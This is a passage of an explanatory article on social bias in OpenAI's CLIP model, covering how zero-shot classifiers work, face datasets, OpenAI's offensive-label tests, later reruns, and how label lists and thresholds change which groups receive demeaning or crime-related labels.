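# Biases and misuse risks in CLIP, and how they carry into classifiers and captions built on it

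## How CLIP works and how classifiers are built on it

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a machine-learning model that OpenAI released in 2021. It takes an image and a piece of text and returns a score for how well they match. A developer can build an image classifier from these scores alone by typing a list of labels. Developers have also used CLIP to search picture collections, clean datasets and connect language models to images.

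CLIP learned from pictures and captions on the internet, and those captions contain social associations as well as the names of things. When OpenAI tested CLIP on photographs of faces, it found that the model assigned demeaning labels to some groups more often than to others. Researchers have since tried to measure how much of this bias passes into systems that use CLIP, and their results are not all consistent.

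### Two encoders and one training task

CLIP consists of two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, which is a list of several hundred numbers, and a text encoder turns a sentence into a list of the same length. The usual way to compare the two lists is cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow in a space of several hundred dimensions and takes the cosine of the angle between the arrows. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

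CLIP learns by matching images with their captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which introduced CLIP, trained both encoders together on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. For a batch of N pairs, the training procedure computes all N × N cosine similarities. For each image, a softmax (a function that turns scores into probabilities adding up to one) converts the similarities into probabilities over the N captions, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the true caption's probability. The same loss is calculated for each caption over the N images, and training minimises the average of the two. This pulls the embeddings of an image and its own caption together and pushes the image's embedding away from those of the other 32,767 captions, which is why the method is called "contrastive".

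CLIP's training uses the caption that already accompanies each picture as its label, so no one has to label the pictures separately. Learning anything in the caption that helps distinguish one picture from another lowers the loss. This includes associations between words and groups of people, if web captions attach a word more often to pictures of one group than to pictures of another.

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, which Radford and colleagues called "unfiltered and uncurated". However, OpenAI collected pairs whose text contained an item from a predefined list of phrases, as Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) note in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, so the list had some influence on which pairs were included. OpenAI has not published the pairs, so research on how training data shape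 the bias relies on OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation whose models were trained on public datasets such as LAION-400M and LAION-2B.

### From a list of labels to a classifier

A zero-shot classifier needs no labelled examples. The developer supplies the names of the classes, and the rest is arithmetic:

1. Write each label into a template such as "A photo of a {label}."
2. Run the text encoder on each sentence and the image encoder on the picture.
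3. Take the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding and each sentence's embedding.
4. Multiply the similarities by about 100 and apply softmax.

The template helps because captions on the web are seldom a single word. By itself it raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, by 1.3 percentage points. The factor of 100 comes out of training, during which CLIP learns a scale for its similarities; Radford and colleagues capped the scale at 100. If c₁ to cₙ are the cosine similarities between the image and the n label sentences, the probability of the first label is

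p₁ = exp(100c₁) / [exp(100c₁) + exp(100c₂) + … + exp(100cₙ)]

Very small differences in cosine similarity can decide which label the classifier chooses. Suppose a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.27 to "a photo of a dog", 0.26 to "a photo of a wolf" and 0.22 to "a photo of a cat". The classifier gives "dog" a probability of about 73%, "wolf" 27% and "cat" 0.5%. The ratio of two labels' probabilities is exp(100 × the difference between their similarities), so a difference of 0.01 makes "dog" about 2.7 times as probable as "wolf", and a difference of 0.05 makes it about 148 times as probable as "cat".

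Only the gaps between the similarities affect the percentages, so the classifier can give a confident answer even when no label fits. If the same classifier is shown a teapot and the three similarities are 0.17, 0.16 and 0.12, each is 0.10 lower than before, but the gaps are unchanged and the classifier again returns "dog" at 73%. It must choose a label from its list and cannot answer "none of these". Adding "none of these" as a label only gives it one more text to compare with the image. SigLIP, a later model of the same family, is trained with a sigmoid instead of a softmax. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) explains that the sigmoid treats each image-text pair independently. SigLIP's scores can therefore be low for every label at once, but a developer who simply takes the highest score will still get a label when none fits.

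Building such a classifier takes a few lines of code. The example on OpenAI's *clip-vit-large-patch14* page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, uses a picture of parrots and the labels "animals", "humans" and "landscape". The labels don't have to be sensible. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021), a short follow-up study from OpenAI, points out that any developer can define a class and "the model will provide some result". The study calls the choice and wording of labels "class design", and changing them can greatly affect the errors on faces.

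### Other systems that use CLIP

A developer who has labelled examples can leave CLIP's image encoder unchanged and train a linear probe, a simple classifier that is usually logistic regression, on its embeddings. OpenAI built one for faces alongside its zero-shot classifier, and *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* uses linear probes on CLIP and other encoders to detect attempts to fool a face-recognition camera, for instance with a printed photograph. A few-shot classifier uses the same embeddings but only a handful of labelled examples per class.

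CLIP can also filter training data. It scores how well images from the web match their captions, and the developer discards the poor matches before training another model on the rest. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examines this kind of filtering on DataComp, a large public collection.

Captioning and chat models use CLIP as an image encoder. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the encoder produces embeddings, a small network called a connector converts them into the format in which a language model receives words, and the language model writes the answer. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion have also used CLIP as a component.

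Zero-shot classifiers and filters use both of CLIP's encoders, while linear probes and chat models of the kind just described use only the image encoder. An association that comes from how the text encoder handles the word "criminal" can therefore affect a zero-shot classifier but not a linear probe. A distortion in the image embeddings can affect all four. This means a finding about one system may not apply to another.

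Most language models that accept images in 2026 still use a separate pre-trained encoder, often CLIP or SigLIP, according to Harwath and colleagues. The exceptions they study, Gemma-4 12B from Google and Inkling from Thinking Machines, feed patches of pixels into the language model with little or no prior processing. OpenAI's original CLIP is no longer the best encoder available. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) paired 70 encoders with three small language models and ranked the 210 combinations by their average score on eleven benchmarks. Two families of CLIP's successors, SigLIP2 and MetaCLIP, took most of the top places. The original CLIP ranked 25th, averaging 49.8 against the winner's 55.0. Most of the encoders tested (43 of 70) learned from images paired with language, as CLIP did.

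### Kinds of harm and bias

A denigration harm is the harm done by an insulting or dehumanising output, such as the label "animal" on a photograph of a person. Agarwal and colleagues take the idea from a 2017 lecture by the researcher Kate Crawford and describe such harms as "offensive or disparaging outputs by the model". The best-known case predates CLIP. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) note in *FairFace* that Google Photos recognised African American faces as gorillas.

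Intrinsic bias is bias that researchers measure in the embeddings, before applying the model to a task. Downstream bias is bias in the outputs of a system that uses CLIP: its labels, search results or captions. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, call downstream bias "extrinsic". One of their measures is the average pleasantness of the 500 texts that CLIP ranks closest to a photograph of someone's face. Bias transfer means that bias in the pre-trained model causes bias in the system. Finding both biases together doesn't establish transfer, since a classifier can also pick up a bias from its own labelled examples.

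Most of the intrinsic measurements rest on one score, the effect size of an embedding association test. The test began with word embeddings, as a counterpart to the Implicit Association Test that psychologists give to people. Take the embedding w of a label, say "a photo of a criminal", and photographs of two groups of people, A and B. The score is

d = [mean cos(w, A) − mean cos(w, B)] / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all photographs x in A and B

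If the label's mean similarity is 0.24 to the first group and 0.23 to the second, and the standard deviation is 0.02, then d is 0.5. A d of zero means no difference, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The formula also works with the roles exchanged, with w as a photograph and A and B as sets of pleasant and unpleasant words. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues use a version with two sets on each side. For each member of two groups, they compute the difference between its mean similarity to pleasant items and its mean similarity to unpleasant items. They then subtract one group's average difference from the other's and divide by the standard deviation of the individual members' differences.

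Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare models whose similarities spread over different ranges, but it removes the absolute size of the gap, which the softmax depends on. In the example, the gap of 0.01 raises the odds of "criminal" against a label that fits both groups equally well by a factor of 2.7 for a typical member of the first group. A model with a standard deviation of 0.004 could have the same d of 0.5 from a gap of 0.002, but the factor would be only 1.2. Models with equal scores can therefore behave differently, which is one reason to measure the downstream outputs as well.

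### Two sets of faces

Researchers need photographs of people whose group they know, and most of these come from two collections. FairFace holds 108,501 faces, mainly from Flickr, in seven racial groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. To keep White faces from dominating, Kärkkäinen and Joo annotated 7,125 random faces, used them to estimate the racial make-up of each country's pictures, and adjusted how many they drew from each country. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged the race, gender and age group of every face, so the labels record how strangers perceived it. Kärkkäinen and Joo kept a label if two workers agreed. If all three differed, they asked three new workers, and discarded the face if those workers did not agree either.

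The University of Chicago's *Chicago Face Database* comes from psychology. Its first version, in 2014, had 158 Black and White people, and the second added 439 more, including Asian and Latino people, for a total of 597. The people photographed stated their own race and gender. The portraits share the same lighting, camera position and pose, so the background can't explain why CLIP treats two of them differently. FairFace is closer to what a deployed system would process. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues preferred the Chicago portraits for their self-identified labels and cleaner images, but they had to blend faces within each group to reach 1,000 pictures per group, which added no new people. The sample is also narrow. Lakshmi, Wittenbrink and colleagues (2021), some of whom also made the database, write in *The India Face Set* that everyone in the database was a volunteer in the United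 States and that those who identified as Asian were mostly US-born with East Asian ancestry.

Both collections have problems with fixed categories, including sorting people into only two genders. For FairFace, Kärkkäinen and Joo started from the US census categories, treated Latino as a race that one can judge from appearance, and dropped Pacific Islanders and Native Americans because they found too few faces. OpenAI used FairFace's categories to test CLIP, and Radford and colleagues said in a footnote that they did so to compare their results with earlier work and did not endorse the categories.

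Perceived race is also hard to label consistently. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, asked two people to judge the race or ethnicity of 648 pictured individuals. Their agreement was 0.654 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They often disagreed on whether a face was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and on whether it was East or Southeast Asian. When annotators mix up two groups, each group's error rate includes some faces from the other, which can make a real difference between the groups look smaller than it is.

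## The limitations and face-labelling errors that OpenAI reported

OpenAI published CLIP's weaknesses along with the model. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* has sections on general limitations and bias. In August 2021, Agarwal and colleagues published the bias tests separately and named the model they had used.

### General limitations in 2021

CLIP recognised common objects well but did much worse on tasks that captions seldom describe. OpenAI's largest CLIP model got 37.2% right in a zero-shot test with 100 aircraft variants. It scored 24.8% on counting objects in computer-generated scenes, about twice the rate of guessing among the eight possible answers. It scored 21.9% on judging the distance to the nearest car in a photograph, slightly worse than guessing among the four possible answers. Radford and colleagues thought a task like judging this distance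 was unlikely to appear in the training data, and expected CLIP to be near chance on many other tasks.

CLIP scored 88.3% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which is worse than logistic regression on the raw pixels. It read printed text in digital images fairly well, but when the researchers searched its training data, they found almost no pictures that resembled MNIST. They concluded that CLIP had done little to solve the general problem of handling unfamiliar data. Its strength came from a training set so varied that most test pictures were familiar.

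Radford and colleagues also estimated that zero-shot CLIP would need about 1,000 times more computing power for training to match the best systems of the time across their tests. CLIP had already processed 12.8 billion images in training, which would take 405 years at one image per second. The published zero-shot scores may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers repeatedly checked their progress on sets of thousands of labelled examples, which a user with a new task would not have. Accuracy could even fall when a user switched from label texts to a few labelled examples. The researchers also listed social bias as a limitation and attributed it to the unfiltered images and captions used in training.

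These scores describe a model from 2021, and later versions have improved on it unevenly. *DataComp* (2023) describes a CLIP model trained on 1.4 billion selected image-text pairs, with the same architecture as OpenAI's ViT-L/14, one of the largest versions of CLIP. The new model reached 79.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.5% for OpenAI's, and averaged 66.3% over 38 tasks, compared with 61.7%. On some of those tasks, however, models stayed close to chance even when they did well on ImageNet.

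### Accuracy on FairFace

OpenAI tested a zero-shot classifier and a linear probe fitted to FairFace's labels on the FairFace dataset. For comparison, it also reported the results of the classifier that Kärkkäinen and Joo trained when they built FairFace. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the six non-White groups combined as "others".

| Classifier | Race, White | Race, others | Gender, White | Gender, others | Age, White | Age, others |
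|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 58.3 | 91.3 | 95.9 | 97.2 | 57.1 | 54.3 |
| CLIP, linear probe | 93.4 | 92.8 | 96.5 | 97.7 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Kärkkäinen and Joo's model | 93.7 | 75.4 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 59.7 | 60.7 |

CLIP's 58.3% accuracy on White faces stands out, but its meaning depends on how OpenAI scored race. It seems more likely that OpenAI accepted any non-White group as correct for a non-White face than that it required the exact group. *DataComp* used the looser rule "to enable comparison to prior results". If CLIP had to name the exact group, its 91.3% accuracy on non-White faces would be hard to believe. On photographs from Twitter, news media and protests, Kärkkäinen and Joo's model named the right group for only 25% of Latino and 38% of Southeast Asian faces, and human annotators confuse some of the same groups. However, Radford and colleagues write in a footnote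 that the comparison is difficult because Kärkkäinen and Joo's model used only two classes, White and non-White, instead of finer groups, which suggests that CLIP did have to name the exact group. If OpenAI used the looser rule, zero-shot CLIP put about 42% of White faces in some other group and about 9% of the other faces in the White group.

The last row of the table is not strictly comparable under either reading. Kärkkäinen and Joo explain in a footnote that the 75.4% comes from a test with four groups (White, Black, Asian and Indian), chosen to match another collection.

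The low score on White faces probably comes more from the labels than from the pictures. The linear probe uses the same image embeddings as the zero-shot classifier, but not the text encoder, and reaches 93.4%, so the embeddings contain enough information to tell White faces from others. *VariFace* (2024), a paper on generating synthetic faces, reports a result that supports this explanation. CLIP correctly labelled 97.1% of the Caucasian faces in a collection with only four race labels, "Caucasian", "Asian", "Indian" and "African". It could not mislabel White faces as "Latino" or "Middle Eastern" because those labels weren't available. The photographs were different too, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

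Gender accuracy was above 95% for every racial group. This does not hold for every later model or every way of grouping people. One model in *DataComp*, trained on pictures with blurred faces, classified 20.7% of FairFace's Black men and 19.3% of its East Asian men as women. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) used fine-tuned versions of CLIP to predict gender on FairFace. It found an AUC, a measure of how well a model separates two classes, above 98% when the results were broken down by race, but large differences between age groups.

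Radford and colleagues warned against reading their accuracy figures as evidence of fairness. They argued that benchmark accuracy is only a rough measure of fairness, because a model with high accuracy and small gaps between groups can still affect those groups very differently. Their example was a company that uses good results on underrepresented groups to justify facial recognition, then deploys it in ways that disproportionately affect particular groups. If a system identifies everyone with 99% accuracy but the police use it in only one neighbourhood, residents there will be subject to all of its errors and monitoring, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

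*FairLens* (2026), a benchmark for high-stakes decisions, draws the same distinction. It groups FairFace with studies that "primarily assess recognition and perception". *FairLens* itself tests whether models reach unequal decisions about people and whether stereotypes enter their reasoning.

Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a classifier gives people labels that no one should apply to a person. A classifier that identifies gender correctly 96% of the time can still label a photograph of a face "gorilla" if someone includes that word among the possible labels.

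### The test with offensive labels

OpenAI made a list of 21 labels to look for denigration harms. Fourteen combined one of FairFace's seven groups with a gender, four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"), and three were related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). The zero-shot classifier chose the closest label for each of 10,000 FairFace images.

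CLIP chose a non-human label for 4.9% of the images, or about 490. It chose a crime-related label for 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women. People under 20 were the most likely to receive either kind of label, and adding "child" to the list of labels greatly reduced these errors. The table shows the percentages by racial group. The last column is the sum of the two before it, since each image receives only one label.

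| FairFace group | Crime-related label | Non-human label | Any of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 | 30.8 |
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 | 30.4 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 | 32.0 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 | 14.5 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 | 21.7 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

CLIP gave non-human labels to 14.4% of Black faces, almost twice the rate for Indian faces and more than two and a half times the rate for White faces. OpenAI's confidence interval for the Black rate, 12.6% to 16.4%, is well above every other group's figure. If the seven groups were the same size, Black faces made up about 41% of all images given a non-human label.

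The crime-related labels follow a different order, with White and Indian faces having the highest rates, Middle Eastern faces third and Black faces fourth. If the groups were equal in size, each would have about 1,400 images, and the sampling error on a rate near 25% would be roughly two percentage points either way. The White and Indian rates are therefore indistinguishable, but the 8.5-point gap between White and Black faces is too large to attribute to chance. Readers who know only that the test found racial bias in crime labels would probably guess the opposite order, and a short summary may leave the order out. *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (2023), for example, mentions "gender and race biases" in this test without naming the groups.

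Black, White and Indian faces received offensive labels about equally often, in 30% to 32% of cases, but similar totals don't mean similar harm. Nearly half of the offensive labels on Black faces were non-human, compared with less than a fifth of those on White faces. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) traces the comparison of Black people with apes back several centuries and describes how it served to justify slavery and colonialism. The label "gorilla" on a photograph of a Black person repeats that insult, while "thief" on a photograph of a White person is also insulting but has no comparable history.

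### Why White faces had the highest crime-label rate

OpenAI's researchers did not explain why White faces came first. One possible reason is that the labels compete. The classifier measures whether "criminal" fits a face better than the other 20 labels, not how strongly the face resembles the idea of a criminal. For most faces, the main rival is the label for the person's own race and gender.

Suppose two photographs both have a cosine similarity of 0.25 to "criminal". The first has a similarity of 0.26 to its correct race-and-gender label, and the second has a similarity of 0.24 to its correct label. If no other label comes close, the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 73% for the first photograph and gives "criminal" a probability of 73% for the second. The results differ only because the correct label fits the first photograph better.

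Zero-shot CLIP was poor at matching White faces to the label "White", perhaps because people who write captions seldom mention that someone is White. With a weak correct label, "thief" or "suspicious person" may have been more likely to score highest. East Asian faces, which received crime-related labels 1.3% of the time, may have had correct labels that fitted very well. But a stronger association between White faces and words for crime would produce the same table, so the test cannot separate the two explanations.

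The non-human labels complicate the comparison further. Without them on the list, some of the Black faces labelled "gorilla" or "animal" would have been labelled "criminal" or "thief" instead. The crime-label rate could then be anywhere from 16.4% to 30.8% for Black faces and from 24.9% to 30.4% for White faces. These ranges overlap, so Black faces might have had the higher rate.

### Weaknesses in the design

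Agarwal and colleagues described their tests as exploratory and "not comprehensive". They tested only ViT-L/14, one of eight models of different sizes and designs that OpenAI had trained, so the results don't show whether the smaller models made the same errors.

Strangers chose FairFace's racial labels, so the group labelled White, which has a rate of 24.9%, probably includes some people who would describe themselves as Latino or Middle Eastern. The true rates for these three groups could be further apart than those in the table.

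FairFace may also overlap with CLIP's training data. Kärkkäinen and Joo took most of their faces from YFCC100M, a collection of Flickr pictures, and OpenAI trained CLIP on a filtered part of the same collection. CLIP could therefore have learned from some of the test photographs and their captions. It isn't clear whether this would raise or lower the rate of offensive labels, but the rate could differ in a deployed system, which would mostly process new pictures.

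OpenAI chose the seven offensive labels itself. They show that CLIP can make this kind of error, but they are too few to show which groups it associates with which ideas in general. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) draws up a broader taxonomy of words. For each word, it retrieves the 100 closest FairFace images in four CLIP models and counts how many come from each group.

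The list also had no label that just meant "person", so CLIP had to assign each photograph either a specific race and gender or an insult. Few real systems would restrict the labels this way.

### Two reruns of the test

*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* replaced the 14 race-and-gender labels with one neutral label, "human being", and kept OpenAI's seven offensive ones. It ran the test on neutral-expression portraits of the 597 people in the Chicago Face Database.

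OpenAI's ViT-L/14 assigned the neutral label "human being" to only 13.4% of the portraits and an offensive label to the other 87%, with "suspicious person" especially common. In OpenAI's own test, the share given offensive labels was around 20%, if the groups were about equally large. The two tests used different portraits as well as different labels, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to the labels. Still, CLIP probably matches few portraits to "human being" because people rarely use those words in portrait captions. Neither 20% nor 87% should be taken as CLIP's expected error rate in other uses.

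In this rerun, the model chose "criminal" for 22.1% of Black women and 20.4% of Black men, whereas OpenAI had found that men received crime-related labels much more often than women. The rerun figures cover one label for Black people, while OpenAI's finding covers three labels for all groups, but the difference in results is still a reason not to treat the gap between men and women as fixed.

*DataComp* stayed closer to the original, keeping the 14 race-and-gender labels and the FairFace photographs but testing two newer models of its own. The first was trained on filtered web data with blurred faces, and the second on similar data plus four outside sources in which faces were visible. *DataComp* also split the offensive labels into two lists, so that the non-human labels no longer competed with the crime-related ones.

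On FairFace, neither model gave a non-human label to more than 0.1% of any racial group. Splitting the label list cannot explain this drop, because removing the crime-related labels can only leave more images for the non-human ones. With the same model, the rate should have stayed level or risen. Blurring cannot fully explain the drop either, since the second model was trained on unblurred faces. Training on web data therefore does not inevitably produce the most notorious error that OpenAI found.

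Both newer models also made crime-related errors, but the ranking of groups by error rate differed from that of OpenAI's model. The first gave these labels to 24.3% of White faces and 4.4% of Black faces. The second gave them most often to Southeast Asian faces (35.3%) and least often to White faces (16.8%). The rate for East Asian faces was 1.3% in OpenAI's model, 8.6% in the first newer model and 30.9% in the second. A developer who picks a different CLIP model cannot use OpenAI's table to predict which group will receive the most crime-related labels.

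## How label lists and thresholds change a classifier's errors

The choice of model strongly affects which people receive offensive labels, but the developer's list of labels matters too. With the same CLIP model and the same image embedding, a photograph can receive an insulting label from one list and a harmless one from another. Agarwal and colleagues drew attention to class design for this reason. Anyone who writes a list of labels for CLIP is making a decision that the people who collected and annotated the training data would have made for older classifiers.

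### What one extra label does

Suppose a developer's list has only two labels, "man" and "suspicious person", and the photograph shows a young boy. The cosine similarities are 0.250 for "man" and 0.255 for "suspicious person". The gap of 0.005 makes the second label exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65 times as probable as the first, so the classifier returns "suspicious person" with 62% probability.

The developer now adds "child", which has a similarity of 0.270. The new probabilities are about 74% for "child", 16% for "suspicious person" and 10% for "man". The classifier now chooses the correct label, but "suspicious person" is still 1.65 times as probable as "man", because that ratio depends only on those two labels' similarities. The extra label hides the association without removing it, so the association still affects other uses of the model. For example, a search program that ranks photos by similarity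 to "suspicious person" uses no competing labels, so the boy's picture keeps its score of 0.255 and its place in the ranking.

The extra label also barely helps people it doesn't fit. If an adult's photograph has the same similarities to the first two labels but only 0.240 for "child", the probability of "suspicious person" falls from 62% to 55%, and the classifier still chooses that label.

OpenAI found this pattern when it added "child" to the 21 labels of its face test. The table shows the percentage of FairFace images in each age group that received one of the seven crime-related or non-human labels.

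| Age | Original list | List with "child" |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 30.3 | 2.3 |
| 3–9 | 35.0 | 4.3 |
| 10–19 | 29.5 | 14.7 |
| 20–29 | 16.3 | 15.0 |
| 30–39 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| 40–49 | 18.5 | 18.2 |
| 50–59 | 19.1 | 18.6 |
| 60–69 | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| Over 70 | 10.4 | 9.4 |

Adding the label "child" removed about nine in ten of the offensive labels on children under ten and half of those on teenagers, but changed almost nothing for adults. Children probably received so many offensive labels at first because every harmless label combined a race with a gender, and none of these described a toddler well. To get the same improvement for everyone, a developer has to predict who will appear in the pictures and include a label that fits each person better than any offensive one. Leaving out the offensive labels is easier, but it only protects people from the words the developer thought of.

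### Which word the developer picks

Words with similar meanings can produce very different error rates. In *Uncovering Bias in Foundation Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) added one extra word at a time to a dataset's class names, such as FairFace's seven racial groups, and counted how often the model chose that word over the real classes. CLIP labeled between 1.2% and 29.3% of faces "thief", depending on the racial group. The range across the seven groups was 2.4% to 29.4% for "criminal" and 34.8% to 83.0% for "fraudster".

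This may be because captions tend to use "fraudster" with head-and-shoulders photographs, which would bring the word close to portraits of anyone. Whatever the cause, the rate of crime-related labels depends on which words are chosen. OpenAI used "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person", and three other words could have produced rates several times higher or lower.

In OpenAI's test, White faces had the highest rate of crime labels. Sun and colleagues' test may help explain why, because its 15 extra words included positive ones such as "hero" and neutral ones such as "person". If CLIP specifically associated White faces with crime, it should label them "thief" much more often than "hero", whereas if the label "White" simply fits them poorly, it should often choose almost any extra word instead. Averaged over CLIP and two other image-text models, ALIGN and BridgeTower, faces labelled White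 or Black had high rates for nearly all of the words, good and bad. Sun and colleagues attribute this to overrepresentation of the two groups in the training data. A poor fit between the faces and their correct labels would explain it at least as simply, and for White faces this is consistent with CLIP's low accuracy at recognising them as White. Because the average covers three models, the result is only suggestive for CLIP.

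They also propose a correction, which multiplies each label's score by a factor learned from 20 labelled pictures per class. It raised average accuracy in 238 of 240 tests. However, no training picture has "thief" as its correct answer, so the procedure improves accuracy on those pictures by making "thief" less likely to be chosen for anyone. This is close to deleting the word from the list, and it doesn't change the embeddings.

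The choice of model also affects which groups receive crime-related labels. The *DataComp* rerun, which put the crime words and the non-human words on separate lists, found the same difference between its two models on UTKFace, another collection of face photographs. The model trained on blurred faces again gave crime-related labels most often to White faces (16.1%) and least often to Black faces (6.8%), while the second model again gave them least often to White faces (10.8%). Both models labeled the same photographs using the same crime words, so the reversal must come from the models. Non-human labels were as rare as on FairFace, at no more than 0.2% of any group.

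### A standard list of objects and animals

The tests so far used insults that researchers had chosen. A developer could also cause offence by accident, by using a standard list of labels that wasn't written to describe people. Many programmers default to ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which are mostly animals and objects.

Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, used this list to classify videos of real people. The researchers, who work at Meta, used two versions of the company's Casual Conversations dataset. The second version has 5,567 participants from seven countries, who stated their own age and gender. The researchers took 26,358 face crops from its videos. They added two labels, "people" and "face", and marked 20 of the ImageNet labels as harmful when applied to a person: 18 kinds of ape and monkey, "pig" and "cockroach".

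On average, 72.9% of the faces with the darkest skin and 21.6% of those with the lightest received harmful classifications. These figures are much higher than the 4.9% of images that received a non-human label in OpenAI's test, partly because of the scoring rule. Hazirbas and colleagues counted a result as harmful if at least three of the five highest-ranked labels for a face were on the list of 20. Only the two added labels, "face" and "people", fit every face, so even if CLIP ranks them first and second, three places remain for other labels. If "macaque", "baboon" and "titi" fill those places, the result counts as harmful although the top two labels were right. The rule can also miss an insult. If CLIP ranked "pig" first, followed by "face", "people", "lipstick" and "sweatshirt", the result would not count as harmful.

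The 72.9% is therefore not the share of dark-skinned people whom CLIP would label as an animal if it gave only one answer. The added labels could fill at most two of the five places, so they could not bring the rate down much. With 18 primates on the list, primate labels can fill the other three even if the embedding of a face only modestly resembles those of primates in general. But the list and the rule were the same for everyone, so they can't explain by themselves why the rate was more than three times as high for the darkest skin as for the lightest.

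Comparing CLIP with BLIP-2, a newer image-text model that also learned to write captions, shows which patterns are specific to one model. BLIP-2's rates of harmful labels were 44.5% for people with the darkest skin and 6.7% for those with the lightest. Hazirbas and colleagues conclude that the disparity is worse in BLIP-2 than in CLIP, since the ratio is nearly seven to one. The absolute gap is smaller in BLIP-2, however, at 38 percentage points against an average of 51 for CLIP. BLIP-2 is therefore preferable for limiting the number of people insulted, since its rate is lower for both groups, but CLIP is preferable for limiting relative risk.

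ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP models, had a higher harmful rate for women (57.5%) than for men (27.5%), while BLIP-2 had a higher rate for men (45.7%) than for women (33.6%). The age pattern also reversed, with CLIP's errors falling more on middle-aged and older people and BLIP-2's on younger people. Only the skin-tone gap had the same direction in every model tested.

The models gave harmful labels much less often to people wearing face masks, and also less often to people with eyewear, beards or moustaches. Hazirbas and colleagues suggest that the models rely on the mouth and nose when they produce these labels. The label list may also explain some of the cases. ImageNet has classes for masks and sunglasses, so when a person wears either, the classifier has a harmless label that fits well and can take a place in the top five, much as "child" did in OpenAI's test. This can't explain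 the drop for beards, which have no ImageNet class, so the covered features probably matter too.

For 245 people, or 4.4% of the participants in the second dataset, the result was harmful in every video they appeared in. Pose, lighting and other details of a single frame therefore don't explain all of the errors.

### Thresholds and the labels below the top

Many image-tagging services return several labels per picture, and the developer sets a threshold that decides how many. OpenAI tested the effect of this threshold on CLIP with official photographs of members of the US Congress, following an earlier study of commercial services by Schwemmer and colleagues. CLIP identified every member's gender correctly, so any differences between the other labels for men and women did not come from misidentified gender. OpenAI then gave CLIP a list of 300 occupations and kept every label with a probability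 above a threshold, first 4% and then 0.5%.

At a 4% threshold, the most probable labels for both women and men included "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. These labels are better evidence of learned stereotypes than "lawmaker", which is correct, because nothing in a formal portrait shows that a woman is a nanny or a man is a mobster.

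The 0.5% threshold is very permissive. If all 300 occupations fitted a picture equally well, each would receive a probability of 0.33%, so a label needs only one and a half times that share to pass. If the best label has a probability of 40%, another label passes the 4% threshold when its cosine similarity is within 0.023 of the best label's, and the 0.5% threshold when it is within 0.044. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged that the labels were of lower quality at 0.5% but argued that their distribution could still indicate bias.

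The softmax divides the total probability among all the labels on the list, so whether a label passes a threshold depends on the other labels as well as on how well it fits the image. Suppose "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman" each have 30% for some portrait and "mobster" has 0.4%, just below the threshold. If the developer deletes "legislator" and "congressman" as duplicates, the softmax redistributes their 60% among the remaining labels, and "mobster" rises to 1%. It now passes the threshold, although its similarity to the portrait hasn't changed.

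OpenAI's second list contained every label that commercial services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft had returned for the same photographs. With this list, raising the threshold did not remove the differences between men and women. At a threshold of 4%, CLIP attached words about appearance, such as "brown hair" and "blonde", to women much more often than to men, and attached "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. The only occupations it attached more often to women were "newscaster", "television presenter", "newsreader" and "judge".

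When OpenAI lowered the threshold to 0.5%, the labels most typical of men also shifted towards appearance, including "suit", "tie" and "necktie". According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, this is likely because words such as "executive" and "military person", which had not appeared for women at 4%, now appeared for both and so no longer set men apart. But the words describing women's looks stayed uncommon for men.

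Some of these labels may be accurate, since a senator can be blonde and a congressman usually wears a tie. The bias is in which labels the system gives the highest scores. At the stricter threshold, a user would see a man's profession and a woman's hair, and checking each label's accuracy would not reveal the problem.

### Moving the boundary between two labels

With two labels, the effect of a threshold is easier to measure. Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation*, asked CLIP to tell men from women in 11,299 frontal photographs, using either the whole face or only the area around the eyes. Their score is

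s = cos(image, male text) − cos(image, female text)

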